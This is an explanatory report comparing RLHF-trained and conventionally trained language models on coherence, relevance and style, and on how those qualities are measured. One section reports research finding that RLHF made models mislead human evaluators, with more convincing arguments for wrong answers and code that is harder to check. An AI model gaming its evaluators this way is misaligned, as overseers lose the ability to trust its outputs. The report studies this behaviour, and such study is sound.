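# Coherence, Relevance and Style in RLHF-Trained and Conventionally Trained Language Models

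## What is compared: training methods and text qualities

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it first on a huge collection of text, then on a smaller set of example answers and, for most assistants, finally on judgments about which of two answers is better. The best-known form of this last stage, called preference tuning, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to train models that summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to the varied requests that customers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was the forerunner of ChatGPT.

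Many people who build or study language models believe that preference tuning makes a model write more coherently, stay closer to the context and keep a more consistent style than imitation training alone. Testing that claim requires knowing what each training stage rewards, what the three qualities mean, and which two models an experiment compares.

### From predicting text to imitating answers

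Pretraining produces a base model. The model reads a document $w$ from the collection $D$ and, at each position $t$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta$ to every possible next token, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training lowers this loss:

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{w \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big]$$

The loss rewards a high probability for whatever token came next, whether the writing is good or bad. A base model therefore continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and goes on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

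Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss and changes the text. Developers collect prompts $x$ with example answers $y$, and they usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to match example answers token by token. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers. Pretraining and SFT together form the "traditional" side of the comparison.

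Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why training a model to imitate human text can fail to produce good text. The loss treats inventing a fact the same as choosing one synonym over another. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the model continues human text during training but its own text in use, where mistakes can build on each other.

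### Learning from comparisons

RLHF starts from the SFT model. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. A reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, then learns to predict their choices:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

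Here $\Delta_\phi$ is the gap between the two answers' scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns that gap into a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the loss assumes, the higher-scoring answer has a 73 percent chance of being chosen when the gap is 1 and a 95 percent chance when it is 3, while a gap of 0 makes either choice equally likely. The loss rewards ranking the pair as the rater did but has no term for the rater's reasons, so a preference for clear structure and a preference for length affect the score in the same way. The choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt and trained on every pair within a ranking, and their labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

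Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own answers score well:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards answers that the reward model predicts raters will like. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)]$. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses about $2.3\beta$ points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where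 the scores are most trustworthy. The penalty also limits how far a small preference can move the model.

The usual algorithm for this step, in the early work at least, is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a further network estimates what score to expect. The difference between the outcome and the expectation yields an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each token. With $\rho_t$ for the token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round, PPO maximizes

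$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

The clipped objective rewards making a token more probable when the answer did better than expected and less probable when it did worse, up to a limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20 percent brings no further gain in that round. Clipping restrains the change in each round, and the KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from the SFT model over the whole run.

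Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the model that exactly maximizes reward under a KL penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

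where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the SFT model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. It therefore cancels. What remains is an implicit score, $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, which comes from the language model itself, and DPO puts it where the reward model's score stood:

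$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO trains the model to widen the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, relative to the starting model. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most weight in each update. In its standard form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes, so the two methods can produce different models even though they share a theoretical objective.

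OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's training procedure used less than 2 percent of the compute and data used for pretraining, and suggests that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That proportion no longer holds for models that go through heavy reinforcement learning.

### Coherence, relevance and style

The names of text qualities are much less settled than the formulas. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) builds on surveys that found over 200 names for quality criteria in evaluations of text-generating systems and reduced them to 71 distinct criteria. Of three papers that claimed to measure "fluency", one measured fluency, one measured grammar, and one measured grammar mixed with logic. The taxonomy sorts criteria partly by whether a judge has to look at the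 output alone, compare it with its input, or compare it with an outside standard, which is a good way to distinguish coherence, relevance and style.

Coherence is how well a text hangs together and can be understood when read on its own. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters almost this definition. *CoheSentia* (2023), a benchmark for coherence in generated text, follows a 1980 account by the linguist Tanya Reinhart, who required sentences to connect formally, agree logically with what precedes them, and bear on the topic and the wider context. This report counts fit with the wider context under contextual relevance instead, which is how well a text answers the prompt and fits what has come before, without unneeded material. Writers on dialogue often merge coherence and relevance. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), for example, defines both "relevance"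 and "local coherence" as a response's connection with the context. They differ in that a judge who can't see the prompt can still rate a text's coherence but not its relevance.

Stylistic consistency is how steadily a model keeps one manner of writing, including tone, formality and layout. In summarization research, as in *OpeNLGauge* (2025), "consistency" instead means that a summary's facts agree with its source.

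Suppose a user writes: "My basil is turning yellow although I water it every day. What should I change? Two sentences, please." One answer reads: "Water it less often, because constantly wet soil deprives the roots of air. Wait until the top inch of soil feels dry." Another reads: "Basil belongs to the mint family, as do sage and rosemary. However, dude, give it way less water!"

The mint-family answer fails on coherence, relevance and style. It uses "however" where there is no contrast, its botany has no bearing on yellow leaves, and its tone shifts from encyclopedic to slangy. Yet it does what the user explicitly asked, naming a change in exactly two sentences, and it contains no false statement. Instruction following and factual accuracy are separate from the other three qualities, and can fail when those three hold. If the first answer had an extra sentence about drainage holes, it would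 break the length limit but read as well as before. If it gave as its reason that water washes the green out of the leaves, it would be wrong but still coherent, on topic and even in tone. Ouyang and colleagues likewise had labelers record separately whether an answer attempted the right task, obeyed explicit constraints and made things up.

The slang made the style inconsistent within a single answer. A model can also be inconsistent across turns, when its style changes over a conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a test in which the model must write three bullet points in a formal academic tone, and later turns ask for something more conversational, then a personal anecdote, then stronger departures. A model that stays formal is consistent but ignores the user's latest request, so a high score is a merit only if the original instruction should take priority. A change in style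 does not necessarily change the content. In the *ConvoDrift* (2026) conversations, where many follow-up prompts ask for a new tone, replies remained close in meaning to the first reply, with an average similarity of 0.89.

Consistency across prompts means that a model writes in the same manner whoever asks and whatever they ask about, so a user who asks a single question cannot observe it. It can also be called sameness. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports earlier findings by Kirk and colleagues that RLHF models produce less diverse text than SFT models, and notes that other researchers call this narrowing "generative monoculture". A company that wants a recognizable assistant may consider it a gain, but a novelist asking for ten different openings will not.

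### Which training stages a comparison isolates

Lambert compares how two models completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated news items, a plant-breeding convention and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model built on that base, answered in two sentences. The second response is clearly more coherent and relevant, but the improvement cannot be attributed to RLHF alone, because Tülu 3 also went through SFT. A comparison can attribute a difference only to the training stages that the two models do not share.

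| Models compared | Training that differs |
|---|---|
| Base and SFT | Imitation of example answers |
| Base and RLHF | SFT and preference tuning together |
| SFT and the RLHF or DPO model made from it | Preference tuning |
| Base and a public "Instruct" model | Usually SFT, preference tuning and often more |

The choice of baseline changes the results even when the baseline's training stays the same. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, but this fell to 71 percent when Ouyang and colleagues added a few examples of the desired output to GPT-3's prompt.

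Only some developers release the checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, needed for a clean comparison. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in sequence as a base model, an SFT version, a DPO version and a final version named "Instruct". That name can mislead readers into thinking the model has had only instruction tuning, when it has had preference tuning too. *Represented but misread* (2026) could follow the OLMo and Apertus families stage by stage, but compared only the base and finished versions of Qwen3 8B. The order of stages also varies, with reinforcement learning coming before DPO in Apertus 1.5 and after it in OLMo 2.

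Correctly labelled checkpoints can still differ in more than the training method being compared. *Coopshift* (2026) compares a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven lineages. It had to trace the InternLM2 SFT model to its actual parent, because a similarly named release had received additional pretraining. A comparison with that release would have partly reflected the difference in pretraining.

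Comparing SFT with RLHF isolates the effect of a whole training stage, which includes more than the preference signal. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 prompts, and the version they called InstructGPT also mixed some pretraining updates into that stage. Preferences had some influence on their SFT baseline too, since they chose its final checkpoint by its reward-model score. This influence is larger in newer models. Tülu 3's SFT stage uses about a million examples, mostly text from other models such as GPT-4o, so an SFT model trained this way may already imitate some of the style those models gained from preference tuning. A small gap between SFT and RLHF in such a family would be weak evidence that preferences contribute little.

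Developers also train current assistants with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the training sequence for its Instruct model as SFT, preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. In some 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models, then combine their skills by having a final model learn from all of them. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, and the developers of the most complex models do not publish the full details. The prose of a finished product therefore doesn't show the effect of RLHF alone.

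## How the qualities are measured and how reliable the measures are

Comparing matched checkpoints can show which training stage caused a difference between two models, but identifying that difference as one of coherence, relevance or style depends on the measure used. Researchers use rating scales, error annotations, choices between two answers, word-overlap metrics, learned metrics and LLM judges. Any of these can be unreliable, giving different results when repeated, or invalid, consistently measuring something else, such as length. Adding raters improves reliability but not validity.

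### Ratings, error marks and choices

The most direct way to measure each quality is to have people rate it on a numbered scale, often called a Likert scale. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries of posts from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary conveys) and overall quality. A coherence score of 1 meant "impossible to understand", a 4 meant "mistakes or confusing phrasing that make it a bit hard to understand", and a 7 meant "perfectly clear". The researchers told labelers to care more about whether a summary was understandable than about its grammar.

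A short, plain sentence can easily earn the top coherence score of 7, and all the models in the study scored high, so the scores do little to distinguish one good model from another. Coverage captures only part of contextual relevance because its rubric penalizes omissions but not padding. None of the four scales measures style.

Raters can look for particular faults instead. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers answer ten yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it went off topic, repeated itself or contradicted itself. The raters agreed well, but less so on factual errors, which take more work to check. Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

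In a finer version of this method, annotators mark error spans. They highlight the exact words at fault and assign them a category and often a severity, as translation researchers do in the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework. Spans show where an answer fails and let a second annotator check the claim. They work well for an irrelevant sentence or slang in a formal paragraph, but less well for weak coherence, because when an argument skips a step, no particular words are wrong. Neither kind of error marking can distinguish between two answers without errors, and current models make some errors very rarely. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found fluency errors in only about 1 percent of outputs.

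Most evaluations report win rates, which come from the same kind of pairwise preferences used to train reward models. Raters find it easy to choose between two outputs and don't need to agree on what a score of 5 means, but they don't give reasons for their choices. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to consider essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, in roughly descending order of importance. Another team's raters may rank these qualities differently, so the same win rate can reflect different mixtures of them.

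The labelers in that study agreed with one another 72 percent of the time, where coin flips would give 50. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement as a share of what is possible beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. When observed agreement is 72 percent and chance agreement is 50 percent, kappa is 0.44. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Agreement ranged from about 85 percent for the best labelers on the easiest comparisons to about 65 percent for the weakest labelers on the hardest, which compared two summaries from the same RLHF model. The researchers agreed with each other about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from oversights and unsettled criteria rather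 than taste, although discussion can also produce conformity.

### Metrics that compute a score

ROUGE, long the standard metric for summaries, counts the words or phrases that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$, the score is usually

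$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE scores matched labelers' preferences about 57 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from their SFT models, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from their RLHF model. ROUGE is also largely insensitive to sentence order, which matters a great deal to coherence. By contrast, the team's larger reward model scored the first three sentences of a post higher in their original order than shuffled in 76 percent of cases. ROUGE also favors SFT in comparisons with RLHF, because SFT trains a model to reproduce texts like the references against which ROUGE measures overlap.

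An example from the same study shows how far the measures can diverge. A Reddit user with two jobs had forgotten to give one boss the schedule from the other job and so got no shifts that week. One candidate summary was the post's title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?" The other, from the larger RLHF model, mentioned the forgotten schedule, the lost week and the wish to make amends. The coherence and overall scores below come from the study. The ROUGE-L scores are calculated with the formula above, using the user's own summary as the reference and counting only exact word matches.

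| Instrument | Title | RLHF summary |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence rating (1 to 7) | 7 | 6 |
| Overall rating (1 to 7) | 2 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The title scores higher than the RLHF summary on coherence because its eight plain words are unambiguous, but much lower on overall quality because it omits what happened. ROUGE-L gives the two similar scores for reasons that have little to do with either judgment. The title shares six words in order with the 33-word reference, which gives 12/41, or 0.29. The RLHF summary, also 33 words long, shares eleven, including "my", "I" and "to", which gives 22/66, or 0.33. If the model had written "What should I do" instead of "What can I do", its score would have risen to 0.36, an increase equal to about three quarters of the original gap between the two summaries.

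Learned metrics replace word counting with a model trained on many rated answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a small network with 150 million parameters, trained on about 19,000 examples. Each example pairs a reference answer with a generated answer and a quality rating $s$ from 1 to 5. PrefBERT takes both answers together as input and learns to predict $(s-1)/4$, the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

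*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier version of the work by Liang, Li and colleagues, illustrates PrefBERT's advantage with a request for a 66-word response about a petition to save *The Exorcist*. One model answer ran to 688 words and got a human rating of 1 out of 5, while another ran to 58 words and got a 4. The long and short answers got similar scores from ROUGE-L (0.06 and 0.08) and from BERTScore, which compares words by meaning (0.82 and 0.80). A general reward model scored the long answer higher (0.37 and 0.22). PrefBERT scored the short one higher (0.45 and 0.82), as the human raters did.

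PrefBERT's designers chose that example, so it shows what the metric can do but not how often. Readers also can't tell from a single number whether an answer scored well for clarity, relevance or tone. When Li and colleagues trained a model with PrefBERT as the reward, the share of its answers with markdown formatting (headings, bullets and bold type) rose from 29 to 81 percent. The metric may therefore reward layout as well as content.

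### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads a rubric and one or more answers and returns a score or a choice. It is cheap and can apply any criterion someone can describe, including coherence. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the scores of two judges, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, with the median expert rating on 320 summaries. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges reached 0.50 and 0.59 for coherence and 0.48 and 0.52 for relevance. This agreement is probably high enough to compare two systems over hundreds of texts, but too low to trust the score of any one text.

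For fluency, the same judges scored −0.42 and −0.11, and crowdworkers scored −0.39, all worse than chance. The wording of the rubric may have contributed. It said there should be no formatting problems, but every summary in the dataset was in lower case, so a judge that followed the rubric literally would have marked down good sentences for missing capitals.

Raw agreement figures make judges look more reliable than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge. A judge's rank among the 21 could shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Two judges already in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated (reliability above 0.95) but showed a marked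 bias toward an answer's position in the prompt, which repeating the test would not reveal.

Scores also depend on how the judge is set up. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found that changing the rating scale alone could shift measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When the task was to mark answers right or wrong, switching judges changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points. Their ratings concerned sentiment and toxicity, but there is little reason to expect ratings of a vaguer quality such as coherence to be more stable. Coherence scores from papers that used different judges are therefore not comparable, but comparing two models under one judge is safer.

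Evidence on whether length biases model judges is mixed. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 gave almost the same average score, about 4 out of 5, to a model trained against PrefBERT and to one trained against a general reward model. Four of the paper's authors, who rated answers without seeing which model wrote them, gave the PrefBERT model 3.36 and the other 2.55. The PrefBERT model averaged 258 words per answer, and the other averaged 710. However, *Reliability without Validity* reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges and recommends that evaluators stop treating this bias as a leading concern under standard pairwise rubrics.

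These findings may be compatible. The 2026 judges are newer than GPT-4, and they chose between answers, whereas GPT-4 scored each answer separately. A judge with a small average bias under one rubric may still favor an answer nearly three times as long as the other.

A more basic difficulty is that a judge can agree with human labels without responding to the intended quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests scoring rules that take no account of that quality and finds that they still reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets. It also proves that a judge's reliability sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for its validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) criticizes researchers for mostly checking whether a judge's verdicts look plausible and stay the same when repeated, and it describes attacks that inflate the scores given by many judges at once.

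### Measuring a steady style

Stylistic consistency can be measured by counting. The simplest measure is a feature rate, which is how often a model uses markdown, contractions, exclamation marks or a stock opening phrase. In Li and colleagues' data, a pattern-matching program found markdown in 29 percent of answers from the starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The rate was 16 percent after SFT on reference answers and 81 percent for the PrefBERT version.

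A rate measures how often a model does something, not how consistent its answers are with each other. If a model uses markdown in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance that two randomly drawn answers either both use it or both don't is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This chance is 0.59 for the starting model, 0.73 for the SFT version and 0.70 for the PrefBERT version. Both kinds of training made the layout more consistent, by about the same amount, although one increased markdown use and the other reduced it.

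Some variation is appropriate. A recipe may need a numbered list and a condolence note should not have one. To tell adaptation from unsteadiness, a researcher can sample several answers to each prompt $x$, measure a feature $f$ such as average sentence length, and split its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x]\big)$$

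The part inside the expectation is the variation among answers to one prompt, which should be small if the style is steady. The rest is variation between prompts, which mixes sensible adaptation with drift. The same calculation works on paragraphs within an answer or turns within a conversation. The method is limited because someone has to choose the features, and irony and condescension are hard to count.

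An authorship classifier can measure style without requiring researchers to choose features in advance. They train it on texts from several models and then test whether it can identify which model wrote new ones. High accuracy means that most of a model's answers contain recognizable traces, including combinations of habits that nobody thought to list. The test prompts must differ from the training prompts, or the classifier may learn to recognize topics instead of style. Accuracy also depends on which models are compared, since two versions of one model are harder to tell apart than two unrelated models. High accuracy doesn't show that a model's style is consistent, because a model that alternated between two unusual styles would still be easy to identify.

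### How wording sways human raters

Most of these measures use human judgment as their standard, so its biases carry over to them. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested human judgment on answers whose faults they already knew. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the factual errors and the language errors, and corrected the results by hand. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in pairs. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

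The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of $d$ points implies an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, where a tie counts as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
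| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. They rated correct long answers only 66 Elo points above long answers with major errors, which gives the correct answers an expected score of 59 percent, compared with 83 percent under the experts' ratings and 97 percent under GPT-4's. But GPT-4 also rated long answers with minor errors above short correct ones, and it penalized bad grammar more than major falsehoods.

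Agreement was poor for every pair that included people, with a kappa of 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts and at most 0.14 for any other such pair. The two LLM judges agreed more, with a kappa of 0.51, but two models can share a bias, so this doesn't show that they were right. According to Wu and Aji, an earlier study reported about 80 percent agreement between LLM judges and people because it excluded ties and inconsistent verdicts. With those included, agreement was about 60 percent.

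Unlike Wu and Aji, who varied the faults, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by giving models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to write in simple or complex language. They collected 1,500 outputs, and crowdworkers marked the errors in them. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues carefully marked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

When the models were given no instruction about tone, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3 percent of outputs, while the authors found them in 20.3 percent. For authoritative outputs the figures were 2.2 and 24.6 percent, and for cautious ones 7.1 and 12.5 percent. Outputs with a more confident tone thus had more errors, and the tone made crowdworkers notice fewer of them. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, but it seems to have hidden repetition,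 which they marked in 3.2 percent of complex outputs while the authors found it in 15.2 percent.

Neither tone nor complexity significantly affected how often crowdworkers reported irrelevance or self-contradiction, which is partly reassuring for the measures of relevance and coherence. However, ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. Confidence may impress raters, or good answers may sound confident, and the data do not separate the two explanations. In addition, the people who designed the test gave the expert marks.

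Those experiments changed the wording by instruction, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied changes produced by training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared SFT models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test the dataset provided for that problem.

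For question answering, the reward came from either a general reward model trained on public chatbot preferences or one trained on human judgments of such arguments. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They judged 250 questions in each dataset.

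| Set-up | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the newer models' outputs, and between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, became less accurate, so carelessness does not explain the result. A change in difficulty does not explain it either, because the last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

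In the question-answering task, people were misled partly because the model's arguments became more coherent. The SFT model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. A higher coherence rating would be accurate here, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the answers were correct.

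Wrong programs, by contrast, became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators fell back on running a few tests, which the programs passed, and approval rose even though the code was harder to read. Approval alone is therefore not a measure of coherence or correctness.

### Halo effects

Even when raters score each quality separately, their impression of one can influence their scores for the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. A model that improved only in relevance or layout could therefore also receive higher coherence scores.

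Hosking and colleagues detected this halo effect by showing raters outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. These outputs were irrelevant but should have contained no more factual errors or internal contradictions than any others. Raters nevertheless marked them down on both. They did not mark them down for repetition or refusal, so the halo effect applied to only some qualities. People who checked an answer for specific errors before scoring it overall also gave scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not checked.

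Asking LLM judges about each quality separately helps, within limits. In a second round, Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy, helpfulness and language in three independent queries. On accuracy, it now rated short correct answers above long ones with minor errors (1158 to 993), reversing its overall verdict. On language, which they defined to include clarity, coherence, grammar and tone, the long correct answer scored 1415, the short correct one 1199 and the long one with major factual errors 995, although none of the three contained language errors. Both length and factual accuracy had therefore affected the language score. A fuller answer may be somewhat clearer, but that hardly explains a gap of 420 points between two answers of the same length.

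Later evaluators have tried to avoid halo effects. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for instance, the LLM judges consider one criterion at a time.

The size of the halo effect in current LLM judges is hard to determine. A strong correlation between two ratings is weak evidence of it, because good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measures the correlation that remains between essays' trait scores after a statistical model accounts for each essay's quality and each rater's severity. This remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across twelve LLM judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it ranged from zero to 0.26 when they were modelled alone, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when the same raters were modelled together with the LLM judges. Because the estimates depend this much on the model, halo figures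 from studies with different methods cannot be compared directly.

One way to test directly whether a judge can rate coherence apart from length and format is to keep the content fixed, change only the presentation, and see whether the coherence score changes. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) does this for scientific ideas, using pairs that present the same idea in different styles, and finds that writing style sways LLM judges. The same design would work for everyday answers, though not every effect of layout on a coherence score is an error. Li and colleagues' human annotators often remarked that heavily formatted answers were more readable, and they may sometimes have been right, since a list can make the relation between points easier to follow.

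## What the training objectives predict

The training objectives suggest how a model trained by imitation might lose coherence and how training with a reward could help. They also show how a slight preference for a wording or layout can come to dominate a model's output.

### Why imitation might harm coherence

Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that the SFT loss does not depend on how much an error matters. Suppose an example answer reads "water it less often". If a model gives "less" a probability of 90 percent and "more" 10 percent, the loss on that word is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. The loss is the same if the model gives "often" 90 percent and "frequently" 10 percent, even though "frequently" would leave the advice unchanged and "more" would reverse it and contradict the rest of the answer.

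Imitation also copies weak examples. Lambert shows that minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the example answers, with distribution $p$, to the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Training can't change the first term, and the second is the SFT loss. The minimum is at $\pi_\theta = p$, so if one example in ten rambles, one in ten of a perfectly trained model's answers will ramble too. Developers can suppress some rare faults by favoring the most probable text during generation, but Stiennon and colleagues note that such search methods can cause repetition.

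Exposure bias is the usual name for the build-up of mistakes when a model continues its own text. Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong when all the preceding text is correct. If a mistake doesn't lead to others, a 300-token answer contains 0.3 wrong tokens on average. If every token after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 41. The training loss is the same in both cases because it is never computed on the model's own continuations.

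Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, but that alone doesn't solve the problem. The usual argument is that a learner who sees its own mistakes learns to recover from them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt this because a language model can only append tokens and can't take one back. Their objection shows that recovery isn't guaranteed, but it seems too strong, since a model can still correct itself in the next sentence or learn to avoid openings that tend to end badly.

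### What a reward on the whole answer adds

Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored only complete summaries. With this kind of scoring, a whole answer can lose reward if its last sentence contradicts its first. Preference comparisons also include examples of what to avoid, as Lambert points out, whereas SFT provides only examples to copy.

None of this guarantees better coherence. The reward reflects coherence only to the extent that raters' choices depended on it, and if both answers in nearly every pair are coherent, the reward model learns little about coherence from the comparisons. A single score for a 300-token answer also doesn't identify where the answer becomes incoherent.

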